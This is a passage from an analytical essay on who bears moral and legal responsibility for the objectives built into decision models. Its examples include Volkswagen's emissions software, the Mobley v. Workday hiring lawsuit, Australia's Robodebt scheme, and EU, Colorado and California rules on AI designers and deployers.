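If all four are true, the designer shares responsibility for the objective, though a client or deployer may deserve blame too. Choice, alternatives and foresight are roughly what anyone needs to be morally responsible for an outcome. The premise about the deployer is meant to rebut the claim that responsibility passed to the buyer along with the product.

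A vendor's engineers might train a model to rank job applicants by predicting which ones recruiters would have invited to interview in the past.

The vendor chose that target even if its engineers only copied it from an earlier product, because they could have changed it. It may be impossible to name one person who made the choice. At CarCorp, managers, analysts and data scientists each contributed a step. The argument still applies to the company as a whole, but how much any one employee is to blame is a separate question.

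The vendor could instead have predicted how well people did in their first year, or compared the skills on a CV with those in the job advertisement. Performance ratings exist only for people who got the job, though, and matching skills penalises applicants who describe the same work in different words. But an alternative only has to be good enough that a careful designer could have used it. If every available target is bad, the designer can still decline to build the model, as the team working on coeliac disease did.

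What designers can foresee depends on what people knew at the time. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* quotes a lawyer, Anthony May, on how bias gets into hiring software without anyone intending it. If a company's executives all went to elite colleges and played lacrosse, a model that learns from them will favour applicants who did the same. This warning is now so familiar that a vendor could hardly call the problem unforeseeable, though it might not have known how large the effect would be. Likewise, a designer who used medical costs as a proxy for illness had a better excuse before Obermeyer and colleagues published their findings in October 2019 than after. Designers can't plead ignorance of a problem that an ordinary test would have found.

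Detection is usually much harder for the deployer. Suppose the software recommends 20% of applicants under 40 and 15% of equally qualified applicants over 40. For an employer with 100 applicants in each group, the expected gap is 5 percentage points, but its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about 5.4 points. The employer could easily see no gap, or one in the opposite direction. With 100,000 applicants in each group, the standard deviation falls to 0.17 points, and a vendor that pooled its customers' data would find a gap almost 30 times that size. However, the vendor would need the applicants' ages and permission to look at the data.

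A deployer's ability to detect the fault can reduce the designer's responsibility but usually doesn't remove it. A hospital is at fault if it knows its model ranks patients by cost and still uses it to find the sickest, but the designer shares responsibility because it chose cost as the target.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's engine software is the clearest case of a designer deliberately building in a bad goal. It made decisions about exhaust treatment rather than people, so it was not a decision model in the sense used here, but the case meets every premise.

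In the United States, Volkswagen sold diesel cars from 2009 with software that could detect an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice of violation, the software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. The emissions controls worked fully only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

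The company pleaded guilty to three felonies in the United States in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The statement of facts it accepted with its plea describes how the decision came about. Staff realised they could not design an engine that both met the new American limits and sold well. Some engineers objected to the software in 2006 and took the matter to a senior manager, who decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

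Volkswagen therefore had alternatives, though these would have required a costlier car or a later launch. It foresaw the extra pollution, since the software's purpose was to hide it. Drivers and regulators had little chance of noticing, because the software recognised the usual test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring cars' exhaust on the road with portable instruments.

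Courts have punished individuals as well as the company. In 2017 American judges sentenced James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, to 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who helped mislead regulators, to seven years. A Munich court gave Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, a suspended sentence in 2023. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four other former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years, another defendant to two years and seven months, and the other two to suspended terms. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, chief executive when the scandal broke, opened in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health. He denies the charges.

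By contrast, nothing suggests that the manufacturer of the care programme's model meant to disadvantage Black patients. The company used its industry's usual target, and it helped look for a better one after researchers showed it the problem.

An objective that would fail as soon as the people it affects learned of it is very unlikely to be an innocent mistake. Volkswagen's objective worked only if regulators didn't know about it, whereas a vendor could print "predicts next year's medical costs" on the first page of a manual. Secrecy alone proves little, because companies also keep harmless things secret.

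An innocent choice of target can still be careless if the designer skipped a check that others in the field would have made. The choice stops being innocent if the designer learns what the target does and keeps selling the model unchanged.

### Objections from the designer's side

Designers often say that the client specified the goal. This is a good defence when the client specified the part that did the harm, as Williamson did with the distribution of grades, but a poor one when the client asked for "better leads" or "the neediest patients" and the designer decided what that would mean in the data. Even a precise instruction doesn't excuse a designer who can see that it will hurt people and builds the model without saying so. Bosch supplied engine control units and their software to Volkswagen and other carmakers. German prosecutors found that the idea for the illegal functions had come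 from the carmakers, but still fined Bosch €90 million in 2019 for negligent supervision.

A vendor might instead call its product a neutral tool, and some products are. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drop everyone over 40, nobody would blame the company that makes the spreadsheet. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling in a lawsuit against the software company Workday, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California uses this example to show where a vendor's liability ends. The employer supplied the objective, and the spreadsheet only carried it out. A model already trained to predict something isn't neutral in this way. General-purpose language models fall in between. An employer who asks one to pick the ten best CVs has written the goal, but the model's training determines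 what "best" means.

Deployers can often reconfigure a model, and they should be responsible for the settings they understood and could change. But a hospital that lowers its cut-off from the 97th percentile to the 90th is still ranking patients by cost, and a deployer who can only turn the model on or off can't choose a different objective. If the designer documents the target, explains its known weaknesses and provides other options, the deployer has a real choice and takes on a good part of the responsibility. A designer who hides the target keeps most of the responsibility, because nobody else can correct it.

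Finally, the engineer may have been an employee doing as she was told. Her employer will normally pay any compensation, but she may still be to blame. Someone who accepted a default loss function without knowing what the product was for deserves little blame. The engineers who wrote Volkswagen's software deserve more, because they knew its purpose. A manager's order reduces the blame, especially if the engineer would have lost her job for refusing, but she may still be punished, as Liang's prison sentence shows.

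### Mobley v. Workday

The leading legal test of a vendor's responsibility is a hiring case. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which makes screening tools, rather than the employers that use them. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at those companies and been turned down every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

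Mobley's case was difficult because American laws against job discrimination apply mainly to employers and employment agencies, and Workday was neither in the ordinary sense. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court found his first complaint insufficient, and he filed an amended one in February 2024.

On 12 July 2024, Lin allowed the main claims to go ahead. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Courts elsewhere had held that an outside company becomes such an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated them to its software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of simply applying the employers' own criteria. Lin saw no basis in the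 statutes for treating software differently from a person who reads CVs.

She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt too, Lin reasoned, apparently nobody would be liable for it. This is the same point as the premise about detection. Because the employers' ignorance protects them, the law needs some way to hold the vendor liable.

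The July 2024 order gave Mobley only a partial victory. Lin dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a policy has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Mobley could ask to revive those claims if evidence of intent emerged. The surviving claims allege *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever its purpose. A vendor could therefore be liable for an innocently chosen proxy, which makes the law stricter than the moral argument, which requires that the designer could have foreseen the harm. But legal liability also requires that employers delegated part of the hiring decision, so a vendor with a bad target might escape liability if its customers ignored the scores.

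On 16 May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). At this stage the plaintiff needs little more than plausible allegations, and the only consequence is that people receive notice of the case. Workday objected that each employer decides whether to turn on the AI features. Lin replied that the group included only people whom the AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, rates the fit between an applicant's skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She left the two sides to work out which ratings count as a denied recommendation. Workday had also warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through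 its platform in the period at issue. Lin did not accept that alleging widespread discrimination was a reason to withhold notice.

A ruling on evidence a year later showed how hard it is for outsiders to check a vendor's model. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided on 29 May 2026 that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were done to provide legal advice. This held even though Workday had said publicly that it tests for bias. Workday also did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, which Beeler found it did not control, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce workforce reports about its own staff, because it uses the same tools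 in its own hiring and the reports might show what it knew about disparities. An employer that buys such software may therefore be told that the vendor has tested for bias but be unable to see the results, which makes it harder to argue that the employer should have found the fault.

Lin's order of 22 June 2026 dealt mostly with California's employment discrimination law. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin rejected this, relying on a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. Plaintiffs who live outside California can use its law because they allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Lin struck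 out one plaintiff's new race claim and a new theory that treated Workday as a direct employer, because they had been added without the court's permission. The ruling on direct liability fits the idea of shared responsibility, since a designer's responsibility doesn't depend on the deployer's guilt.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes of applicants for claims about race, sex, age and disability. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers who have read the motion say it reports rejection rates for Black applicants more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and more than 15 for women. These figures make chance an implausible explanation, but they don't measure the size of the gap. With a million applicants in each group and a rejection rate of about 90%, a difference of three-quarters of a percentage point would be 18 standard deviations.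 The figures also don't show whether the software or the recruiters caused the gap.

Workday set out a serious defence in two filings on 10 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. The company describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. Two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and each customer configures them. Workday also argues that there is no evidence the AI scored the great majority of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because of a lack of data, and gave no opinion on what caused the disparities. It adds that applicants report the same rejections and unanswered applications from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had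 not.

That comparison is a good reason to doubt that the software explains any particular person's rejections, because most applications fail anyway. It is weaker evidence about the average effect, because a modest disadvantage would be hard to detect from the recollections of people who were mostly rejected everywhere. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* reports that Workday also says most customers never used Candidate Skills Match. If so, many of the applicants may have no claim, however badly the feature works.

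Workday also told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its customers keep full control of hiring, and that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. The claim about control matters a great deal, and whether it holds depends on how recruiters use the scores. Leaving out protected traits is a weaker defense, because the model that ranked patients by cost did not use race either, and a graduation year on a CV reveals an applicant's approximate age.

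Lin is due to hear both of Workday's November requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate against anyone. So far, one federal trial court has ruled that a vendor can be sued as its customers' agent if the allegations are plausible. That court's rulings do not bind other judges.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

European law instead bases liability on whether the product was defective. The EU adopted its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) in October 2024. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Injured people will sue under those national laws, not under the directive itself. Products already on the market by that date stay under the 1985 rules.

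The directive defines software as a product, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud, and its preamble includes AI systems. The developer counts as the manufacturer. The rules cover free and open-source software only if someone develops or supplies it commercially. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking account of its foreseeable use and, for software that learns, the effect of that learning.

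Suppose a hospital buys a model to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The designer trained it to predict length of stay instead of danger to life, and a patient with a low score dies in the waiting room. The family could argue that this target made the product unsafe for its intended use. They would not have to show which engineer chose it or why. If the designer did not obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court would presume that the model was defective. The court could also presume a defect if one seemed likely and technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. The designer could not reduce what it owed the family by showing that a nurse should have caught the error.

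Several of the designers' objections reappear as narrower legal defences. The maker of a component is not liable if the larger product's design or its manufacturer's instructions caused the defect, so "the client specified it" can sometimes succeed. A manufacturer can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Its own ignorance is not enough, and member states may limit this defence. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, then puts it on the market or into service, becomes a manufacturer itself.

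But the directive would not help Mobley. It provides compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Its preamble states that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss are not grounds for a claim by themselves. Someone who loses a job offer, a loan or a university place because of a badly chosen target has to rely on other laws. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some of those claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

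### California's bar on blaming the machine

A designer might admit to building a model but blame the model for the harm. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that this is a growing problem, because the law expects harm to come either from a tool that somebody controls or from a person who can be sued, and modern AI systems fit neither description. The more steps a system takes by itself, the easier it is for developers and users to say they neither intended nor foresaw the result. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat the goals a system pursues, its predictions and its safeguards as evidence of the choices people made. This seems sensible as long as courts remember that a system can pursue a goal nobody gave it on purpose.

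Since 1 January 2026, California has not allowed designers or deployers of AI to defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused an alleged harm autonomously. The rule, which Assembly Bill 316 added to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI.

Under the law, the plaintiff must still prove a valid claim, such as negligence. Defendants can still present evidence that the AI didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly or wholly at fault. For example, a developer that can't argue "the model decided by itself" could still argue that a hospital ignored clear instructions about which patients the model was for.

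The statute would therefore do little against Workday's main argument, which is that its customers, not its software, make hiring decisions. Workday does not claim that the software acted on its own, and section 1714.46 leaves a defendant free to blame its customers.

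## When deployers are responsible for the objective

If Workday's customers make the hiring decisions, as the company argues, they share responsibility for how applicants are chosen. An organisation that buys a finished model still decides whether to use it, for what purpose and on which people, what threshold to set, and what happens as a result of the model's output.

A target that is right for one purpose can be wrong for another. A hospital's finance office could set a budget using a forecast of next year's medical costs, and cost would be the right target, but the same forecast is a poor guide to who needs extra nursing. The vendor in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues sold its model for choosing patients, so it shares the blame for that mismatch. If a hospital bought a budgeting tool and used it to decide who gets extra nursing, the hospital alone would have created the mismatch.

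The threshold that makes sense depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that estimates the probability that a claim is fraudulent, and that a missed fraud does 10 units of harm. If a flag leads to a phone call, a false alarm might do 1 unit of harm, and the threshold that minimizes expected harm is 1/11, or 9%. If a flag stops the claimant's payments at once, a false alarm could leave a family unable to pay its rent. If that counts as 50 units, the threshold rises to 50/60, or 83%. An agency that starts with phone calls and later stops payments at the same threshold has changed the objective, even though the model is the same.

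These choices make a deployer responsible in much the same way as a designer. The deployer made them, could have made others, and can often foresee who will suffer if they are wrong. It can also keep its old procedure, an option that is easy to overlook. It usually owes duties directly to the people affected, as a hospital does to its patients, while the vendor may never deal with them.

The argument for holding deployers responsible is weaker when somebody else made the choices. England's exam boards issued the grades in 2020, but Ofqual had set the method. If a statute required judges to follow a particular risk score, the legislators would be mostly responsible for its use.

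### Models that the deployer cannot inspect

A deployer that was never allowed to look inside a model has a good excuse for some of its faults. For example, Workday has kept its bias tests confidential, and an employer with 100 applicants in each age group could easily miss a gap of five percentage points.

But a hospital manager doesn't need source code to ask what a model predicts, and the answer "cost" should have prompted more questions. She can ask which patients the designer tested it on. She can run it alongside the existing procedure for a few months, without acting on its output, and have staff examine the cases where the two give different results. If the vendor won't answer, she can buy something else or use the model only where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

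Ignorance of a model's objective excuses a deployer that made a reasonable effort to find out. A hospital that asked about the target and got a false answer has a strong defence, but one that never asked took a risk with other people's health. Small buyers have a harder time finding out. A school with 400 pupils, for example, can't force a multinational vendor to explain its product. The school can still decline to use it, though that is a hard choice if every rival product is equally secret.

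### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to claim back welfare payments. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, both designed and deployed the scheme. The central calculation was simple enough to do by hand, so nobody could argue that the model was impossible to inspect.

Unemployment and student benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office held earnings figures from employers, but these covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided each total evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

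In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above that. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the year's other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings, and receives 13 × 500 = A$6,500.

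Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit should have fallen by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 each fortnight. The calculation therefore gives an overpayment of 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. For others, it can also err in the claimant's favour. A man who claims all year and earns A$200 every second fortnight should lose A$50 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$650 in total. His average is A$100 a fortnight, which results in no reduction. An error like that would not produce a debt notice, so the mistakes that reached people were the ones in the government's favour.

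The scheme had a bad target, in the sense used earlier, because entitlement depended on fortnightly income and the scheme used a yearly average instead. The answer would be wrong even if the tax data were accurate and the division correct.

The department also changed how it handled mismatches with the tax records. Officials had previously treated a mismatch mainly as a reason to investigate, and might ask an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the department's estimate themselves, by checking the figures online and supplying payslips that could be several years old. If they did not reply or had lost the payslips, the department could base a debt on the averaged figure.

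Jones reports in *Fearful and forceless* that the government unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), it wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

#### The savings and the warnings

The Cabinet approved the proposal as a 2015–16 budget measure. Mortgage Business quotes the later Royal Commission, a public inquiry, on how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". A savings target creates a poor incentive here because a false debt counts as much as a real one until somebody successfully disputes it.

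In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against debts based on averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that there were numerous such decisions, yet the scheme continued. The Department of Human Services did not appeal them, so no higher court had to decide whether averaging was lawful. In August 2018, an outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that the practice was unlawful, but the department never asked the firm to finish the advice.

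The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled all debts that relied on averaging, according to APRA (2024), a financial regulator that summarised the inquiry's report. Prime Minister Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister when the scheme began, apologised that June. The New Daily puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion, much of it in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

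#### Who was to blame

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. Its report, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also made findings about individuals:

- Morrison had allowed the Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why advice that the scheme needed new legislation had disappeared from the final proposal.
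- Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism.
- Stuart Robert, another minister, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with figures he knew could not be right.
- Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, had kept silent about the misleading effect of the Cabinet proposal and did nothing of substance when she learned of the legal problem.

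Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed section of the report. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as Morrison and five public servants. The NACC initially declined to investigate, but reversed that decision and began investigating in April 2025.

The NACC published its findings in March 2026. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer either person to prosecutors, because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence,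 and criminal courts can't use key admissions made during its investigation. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four.

In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the NACC's result as a rejection of the Royal Commission's main findings about him. The two bodies were partly answering different questions, since a minister can fail to make an obvious inquiry without being corrupt, but they also disagreed about his conduct. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC attributed his failure to spot the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. If the NACC is right, the officials who gave the advice deserve more of the blame and Morrison less, though he remained accountable for the measure he took to Cabinet.

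Public servants also faced disciplinary proceedings. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported that by June 2024 the Public Service Commission had found seven current and former staff in breach of their obligations. By September the number was twelve, including Campbell and another former head of Human Services. The compensation came from the government, and most of the people who made the decisions paid nothing. Current staff could be fined, reprimanded or demoted, but the commission had no power to punish those who had left.

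Robodebt is the clearest case of a deployer's responsibility because the department had no excuse. It chose the purpose of the calculation and the consequence, it could have used the older method of checking with employers, and it had internal advice that the calculation was unlawful. Blame is harder to divide among individuals, since some of them hid what others needed to know.

### Providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act

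The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, divides duties between the "provider", roughly the designer, and the deployer. Its strictest rules concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Others are listed in Annex III, which includes systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

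The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, test its accuracy and write instructions for use. It must also keep technical documentation that includes what the system is designed to optimise. This comes close to a duty to write down the objective, but the documentation is mainly for regulators. Deployers get the instructions, which cover the system's intended purpose and known limitations.

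Article 26 gives the deployer duties of its own. It must:

- use the system according to the instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and report the problem if it presents a serious risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
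- tell workers, and the people whom Annex III systems help to make decisions about, that it is using the system.

Most of these duties concern using a system for the purpose its provider intended. Under Article 25, however, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

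A company that buys software for summarising documents and uses it to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation, because ranking applicants is a high-risk use. A bank that took a system assessed for hiring and used it to approve loans would be in a similar position, because the act treats a change to the assessed purpose as a substantial modification. This matches the moral argument that whoever changes the purpose has chosen part of the objective and should answer for it.

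The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, specifies that this help includes documentation, warnings about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. It also adds fines for providers that refuse. But a provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A deployer that does so anyway could acquire all the provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them.

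None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules will not apply to systems already on the market by the relevant new date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An employer could therefore use an old hiring model for years without being subject to Article 26.

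### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. According to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*, the old law would have required impact assessments and programmes to guard against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026. From 1 January 2027, it covers decisions in which an automated system materially influences someone's access to things like jobs, housing, loans or public benefits.

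| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before a decision | Gives deployers the intended and known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review | Gives people clear notice that it uses the system |
| Afterwards | Notifies deployers of important updates | Within 30 days of an adverse decision, explains the decision and the system's part in it; on request, offers a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review |
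| Records | Keeps them for at least three years | Keeps them for at least three years |
| Liability for discrimination | Applies only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to, and the output materially influenced the decision | Covers the deployer's own acts and omissions, including uses the developer never intended |

In a discrimination case, courts must divide liability between developer and deployer in proportion to their fault. If an applicant's loss were $100,000 and the vendor were 70% at fault, the vendor would normally owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The statute does not make either one liable for the other's share, though existing law may. The statute also voids contract terms that would make one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct. Without that rule, a large vendor could use its standard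 contract to pass the cost of a bad target to every customer.

The statute requires a developer to disclose a model's intended uses but does not expressly require it to disclose the target variable. A developer could give the intended use as "helps select patients for extra care" without telling the buyer that the model predicts cost. Once the developer knew that predicting cost was a problem, it might still have to disclose this as a known limitation. The hospital in the care programme would be largely exempt anyway, because most of the law applies to healthcare organisations covered by federal health privacy rules only when they make employment decisions.

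The new duties create no private right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce them, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended after the AI company xAI challenged the earlier law in court. Even if the new duties take effect on time, how they work will depend heavily on the attorney general's rules.

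### When producing the score is the decision

Dividing duties between a designer and a deployer is harder when both deny making the decision. A German woman, known in court papers as OQ, faced this problem after a lender refused her a loan. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that calculates credit scores. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she said were wrong.

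SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions. When the data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act, OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by law come with safeguards. People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) describes the Wiesbaden court's concern that, if only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because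 it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court's press summary, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes the score in such cases as having a "determining role". The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders did draw strongly on the score, but it still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

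The ruling makes a credit agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. SCHUFA could send identical scores to two banks. If one almost always refuses people with low scores and the other has staff assess each application properly, only the first bank's practice turns the score into a decision. The agency doesn't run either bank, but it can ask its clients how they use its scores and set conditions in its contracts. The ruling doesn't excuse the lender either, because the lender chose to rely so heavily on a number it couldn't explain.

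The same reasoning weakens "we only supply information" as a general defence. If recruiters almost never interview anyone whom a vendor's software rates "low", a low rating is in practice a rejection, whatever the contract calls it. The CJEU's ruling concerns European data protection, so it has no force in Mobley's case, but his lawyers and Workday disagree about a similar question of fact.

### Objectives written as instructions

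A deployer can write much of the objective for a general-purpose language model. A recruitment manager might enter this instruction: "Score each applicant from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to stay for two years. Reject anyone who scores below 6 or has spent more than a year out of work." The manager has set a target, a threshold and a constraint. The manager is responsible for the rule about time out of work, which would exclude many parents and people who have been ill.

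The developer still sets limits and shapes how the model interprets the deployer's instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes rules that a deployer's instructions cannot override. Within those rules, a model should ordinarily follow the instructions, but it has to fill the gaps where they are vague or incomplete.

This suggests a way to divide responsibility for a harmful result. If the harm follows from the manager's words, as with the rule about time out of work, the deployer is mainly responsible. If the manager asks only for "the best ten" and the model favours younger applicants, the developer trained the model that interpreted "best", but the manager chose to leave the word undefined. If she writes "reject everyone over 40" and the model complies, she is plainly to blame, and the developer may also be at fault for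 not preventing an obvious misuse. The model might also depart from an instruction in order to avoid harm, and its objective would then differ slightly from the one the deployer wrote.

European and Colorado law may treat the manager's company differently. Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose systems, so a company that turns a chatbot into a hiring tool appears to become its provider. Under the Colorado statute, a company that develops a tool only for its own use does not count as a developer, but it would still have a deployer's duties. The chatbot's original developer can stay outside the Colorado law if nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for decisions like hiring and its usage policy forbids them. The chatbot no longer meets those conditions once an employer sets it up to rank applicants.

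An employer can change this kind of objective in a minute, without an engineer's help and perhaps without leaving a record. It should therefore keep every version of its instructions, with the date and the name of the person who approved it. Otherwise, a rejected applicant or the company's own lawyers may be unable to find out which rule applied.

The manager can also test the model without seeing inside it. She could create 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent age and submit each CV separately with the same instruction. Suppose the model rejects only the older applicant in 70 pairs and only the younger one in 20. The gap is 50 pairs, or 5 percentage points. If age made no difference, the standard deviation of that gap would be about √90, or 9.5 pairs, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Invented CVs leave out some of the ways real careers differ with age,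 so finding no gap wouldn't prove that the tool is fair. But the test is simple enough that an employer who skipped it would find it difficult to argue that it had no way of finding out whether the model treated older applicants differently.

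## Whether responsibility can fall between the people involved

An employer can test a hiring model carefully and still not know that it will reject a particular applicant for a bad reason. The vendor may not have known either. If neither could have foreseen the rejection, it can seem that nobody is responsible for it. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for blame.

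The term comes from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would cause more and more harms of this kind. The argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control each thing it does.
3. Some of the harm it causes therefore has no responsible person.

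Matthias says that the maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, because the manual describes how the machine will behave. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory has no fixed behaviour for a manual to describe. If it learns by trial and error, its maker can't remove all the errors, because it needs some of them to learn.

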